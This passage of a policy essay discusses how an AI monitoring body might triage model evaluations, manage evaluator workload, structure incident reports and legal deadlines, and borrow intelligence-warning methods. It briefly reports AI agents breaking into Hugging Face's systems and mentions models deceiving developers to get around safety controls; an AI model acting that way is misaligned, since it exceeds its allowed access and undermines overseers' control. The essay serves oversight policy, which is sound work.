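Other regulators sort their cases in much the same way. ONRSR's *Notifiable Occurrence Reporting Requirements Guideline* lets Australian rail operators wait to report the least serious category of incident, as long as they submit the details in time for their periodic safety report. The EU code asks AI developers to run light tests at preset points and to test more thoroughly if the results call for it. Regulators may have to sort cases this way, since the code's lead drafters expect hundreds of models to pass the EU's computing-power threshold within a few years.

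Triage saves time but lets some dangerous models through. Suppose that two of the twenty models each month are dangerous, that a full assessment always detects them, and that screening misses one in ten. The body would then miss an average of 2.4 dangerous models a year. It would save 860 person-days a month compared with fully assessing every model, or 10,320 a year. That is 4,300 person-days for each missed model, or about 18 years of one evaluator's work. The saving may not be worth it if a missed model could help criminals shut down hospitals.

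The body can do more than four full assessments without doing all twenty. Suppose it also assesses the four models that came closest to failing the screening, and this halves the misses. Preventing each of those misses takes 2,400 person-days. Assessing the remaining twelve models as well would prevent the other half, but would take 7,200 person-days per miss, so borderline models are the best use of extra time.

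These figures probably overstate how well triage works, because real misses aren't random. A quick screening is most likely to miss a model whose abilities are hard to elicit, and if the evaluators are wrong about how an attack would work, every model may pass.

Davis advised choosing subjects for strategic warning by their potential damage rather than their likelihood. He also suggested asking policymakers which developments worried them most. An evaluator could apply the same rule by giving open-weight models a full assessment at a lower screening score than other models, since nobody can recall them after release.

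### Why a busy team is a slow one

When testing fills only 28 per cent of staff time, a director who fills the rest with more tests will make waiting times rise much faster than workload.

In the simplest model of a queue, one team tests one model at a time, releases arrive at random, and the length of a test varies a good deal. If ρ is the share of the team's time that tests take up, then

average wait before a test starts = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average length of a test

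When a testing team is at 50 per cent load, a new model waits on average as long as one test takes, and at 90 per cent it waits as long as nine tests take. If a test takes five days, the average wait is five days at 50 per cent load and 45 days at 90 per cent. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launch. Including the test itself, a team at 50 per cent load would typically have had a result in ten days, but a team at 90 per cent would have needed 50.

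The wait grows because a busy team has little spare time to catch up. When three models arrive together, a team at half load soon clears the backlog, but a team at 90 per cent is often still working through it when the next group arrives. If every test took exactly five days, both waits would halve, but the wait at 90 per cent would still be nine times the wait at half load. Several teams sharing one queue would have shorter waits at either load, but the ratio between the two waits would be even larger. Real launches also cluster more than random arrivals do, which makes waits longer.

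The director could therefore assign 34 of the 60 evaluators to launches. They have 680 person-days a month. Screening and full assessment take 340 of those, and the evaluators can spend the rest building tasks and checking old results, which they can pause when a model arrives. The other 26 evaluators have 520 person-days a month for long studies and don't take part in launches.

If all 60 people shared the launches instead, each new model would get attention sooner, but any researcher might be called away from a study at any time. Under the split, if releases rose by 80 per cent, the launch group would be at 90 per cent load, and models would wait about nine times as long as before. The director would then have to screen more strictly or borrow researchers, and it would be better to choose between these in advance.

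### A short report, then a full one

Accident investigators publish in two stages. International aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and a final one within a year if possible. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control similarly publishes rapid risk assessments early in an outbreak and updates them as it learns more.

Australia's rules for medical devices connect the two stages to longer research. According to RAPath's *Reporting Timeframes*, an unofficial guide, the company responsible for a device can start with a report with limited information. It must then send an update at least every 30 days and a final report within 120 days. The final report must cover similar events over the previous three years, so the company has to look for a pattern before it finishes with an incident.

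An AI body could copy that last requirement. Its first report on a new model would give the scores, the tests not yet run and a date for the full report. The full report would compare the model with every similar one from the past three years, which would extend the trend record and make slow research part of the evaluators' work on each launch.

But many people will read only the first report. If it wrongly reassures them, a correction four months later may come too late, especially for a model with public weights. Several versions of one test result could also look like independent confirmation, as Curveball's repeated reports on Iraqi weapons did. Each version should therefore state which tests it repeats from earlier versions and list any new ones separately.

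The second report is also easy to postpone. A body that promised a full report on each of 20 releases a month would soon break that promise, so it should probably promise one only for the four models that get a full assessment.

### Deadlines in law

A legal deadline makes a report harder to postpone. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets developers amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require them to, so only the first stage of a two-stage system is mandatory in California.

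Other laws set shorter deadlines. Illinois and New York both allow 72 hours (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and New York's lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Companies have two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

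A longer deadline is sometimes better. ATSB's *Summary of Consultation Paper* (2022) covers a proposal to lengthen the deadline for written reports on Australian transport accidents from 72 hours to seven days. After three days, a developer may know that an AI agent got into another company's computers, but not how. OpenAI took several days even to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The deadlines in California and Illinois allow for such delays because they start when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. This also means a developer can take longer to report an incident if it doesn't look hard for one.

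Under Australia's transport security rules, a company that voluntarily reports an incident within 24 hours, and investigates it within 21 days if asked, can expect not to face enforcement action, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Industry guidance transport security incident reporting*. AI developers might report more near misses on those terms, though the public might object if a company escaped punishment for a serious failure.

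The legal definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to National Law Review. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it on that ground. OpenAI might have had to report it on another ground, because the law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls. A body that wants to study near misses will need other sources besides legally required reports.

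These deadlines all apply to companies. The California office must review each report, but the statute sets no deadline for the review. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to sort incident information as one of the choices California must make at the start, and warns that these early choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

The law does set one deadline for slow work. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. If the report is late, a legislator can ask where it is. The report may not be very informative, because the office has to combine incidents and leave out names. If only three or four incidents were reported, it may have to be vague about all of them. Even so, a legal requirement is a simple way to protect slow work.

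### What would change the judgment

People doing slow work can also tell those doing fast work what to look for. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic arm from 1993 to 1995, developed a method for this after studying the agency's failure to warn of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990.

In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait, analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. As Davis recounts, this judgment depended on the assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. So many analysts shared the assumption that they rarely examined it, and they didn't tell readers how much their judgment depended on it. The same facts could have supported the opposite conclusion, since a government with large war debts might want its rich neighbour's oil.

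MacEachin called such assumptions linchpins. He wanted analysts to state them and to say which had little evidence behind them. They would then name signposts, along with triggers, which are events that could invalidate a linchpin. He contrasted this with a "predictions sweepstake", in which analysts competed over whose conclusion would go on the page.

Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of the Cold War on the US government's warning staff, worked with longer lists of signs. In *Anticipating Surprise*, she describes how analysts use quiet times to list the steps a hostile state would probably take before attacking. They base these indicator lists on logic, history, the state's military doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. AI evaluators have rough equivalents of these sources in their risk models, the known habits of hackers, and incidents such as those of July 2026.

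Analysts still have to interpret the evidence that matches a list. Egypt's preparations in October 1973 would have matched many items on any such list, but Israeli analysts explained them as an exercise. MacEachin's method helps because analysts have to say beforehand which finding would count against their judgment.

Suppose an AI monitoring body judges that, until the middle of 2027, freely downloadable models will stay at least four months behind the best closed models at hacking. The most important assumption behind this judgment is that open developers will need at least four months to reproduce what the leading companies have done. Another is that the leading companies will keep their model weights secret.

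A useful signpost would be an open model that matches a closed model less than four months old on both short hacking tasks and a simulated network. Requiring both tests makes a false signal from leaked questions or one lucky run less likely. A weaker signpost would be a gap between open and closed models that shrinks for three open models in a row, even if it stays above four months. The triggers are events that could close the gap suddenly, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or a leading company's decision to publish its model's weights.

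The people testing new models can then include the tasks that check the signpost in every screening of an open model. If a model matches, they test it again on fresh tasks within five days. Someone who didn't write the original study decides within two weeks whether the judgment still stands. If a trigger occurs, they don't wait for test results, because the reason for expecting a four-month gap no longer holds.

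This takes discipline that busy offices may not have. By the late 1990s the CIA taught the method to new analysts, but its inspector general found in 1999 that pressure for speed, brevity and firm conclusions hindered careful methods of this kind. A fixed schedule may help. In the 1980s the agency produced a quarterly on political instability that tracked specific indicators for each country. According to Kerr and colleagues, former managers of intelligence analysis who may have been biased in its favor, policymakers used it to spot trends and intelligence collectors used it to decide what to look for.

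A signpost is also useless if nobody outside a company can see it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes this point about AI that automates AI research, where much of the best information stays inside the companies. California may get some of that information. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers still won't see them.

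### Ready or surprised

Even good signposts will miss some events. In 1996 a working group on intelligence reform, which Davis quotes, proposed judging warning by "were we at an appropriate level of readiness" rather than "were we surprised". The group thought it mattered more for a country to be well prepared than to expect a particular attack. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can survive an AI-assisted attack that nobody predicted.

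The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a hard case for the readiness standard. Using the public record, Davis concluded in 2003 that intelligence agencies had warned of a rising danger of a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States, and that officials had received the warning and believed it. The officials still didn't take adequate protective measures, partly because these were costly and inconvenient. The government clearly failed by the readiness standard, but it is much less clear that the analysts did. If analysts are rated by what officials do, a good warning that officials don't act on will count against the analysts.

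The word "appropriate" also needs a limit, or the standard will encourage endless preparation, even for threats that aren't real. In 2003 the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons that didn't exist. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests setting a limit by putting a price on the most severe AI risks, as the US government has for years required insurers to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. A government could then compare the price of a disaster with the cost of preparing for it, although it would still have to guess how likely the disaster was.

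Readiness has a practical advantage: an AI body can measure it without waiting for an attack. If evaluators warn that models can break into small networks, they can find out within three months how many hospitals have installed the missing updates, or run a drill and time how long a hospital takes to restore its systems. Britain's AI minister took a similar view in September 2026, urging countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*).

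A monitoring body should probably keep two scores, one for whether its warnings were clear, early and supported by evidence, and one for whether anybody prepared. If the first is high and the second is low, better analysis won't help much. The body may need to involve officials earlier by having them help choose the subjects and share ownership of the indicator lists, as Davis recommended.

### Proposals for an early-warning body

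Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made an early proposal for official monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments to measure the abilities and effects of AI systems continuously, and to use the same measurements to steer long-term policy and to notice new threats quickly.

Later proposals focus more on getting urgent information to the right people. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a clearinghouse for evidence that a model can do something both useful and dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) divides the people in such a system into finders, who discover the ability; coordinators, who sort the reports; and defenders, who act on them. The defenders matter because outside findings often produce no visible response, as the Belfer Center found.

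The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made the subject more urgent. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compares the dispute to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along, and argues for an AI threat fusion centre where the two would routinely share information. She expects biological threats to be harder to handle than cyber attacks, because cyber attacks are common and organisations already have ways to exchange information about them, while government and AI companies have no such channels for biological threats.

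IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes making ODNI the federal hub for AI risk information, working with CAISI. ODNI can reach the intelligence agencies more easily than CAISI can. But ODNI abolished its own long-range group in 2025, so a hub there might pass on warnings quickly and have no one to analyze them together.

Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber defence agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes an AI risks council that would meet weekly in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Intelligence officials and technical leaders from the AI companies would examine incidents and near misses together, asking what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Each week, a classified assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more tests or an emergency response.

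Giving one official the responsibility is a good answer to the problem of 2001, when officials believed the warning but didn't do enough about it. The weekly assessment is more doubtful. Davis mentions a senior policymaker who was indignant at warnings he thought analysts wrote just to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. A council that has to find a dangerous story every week will probably find one, and the official may stop reading closely within a few months. Company leaders would also be helping to judge their own products.

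The council could still meet weekly to share incidents, which companies and agencies need to do quickly. It could write a full assessment when a signpost appeared, or every three months if none did, and a few analysts could work only on the next assessment in between.
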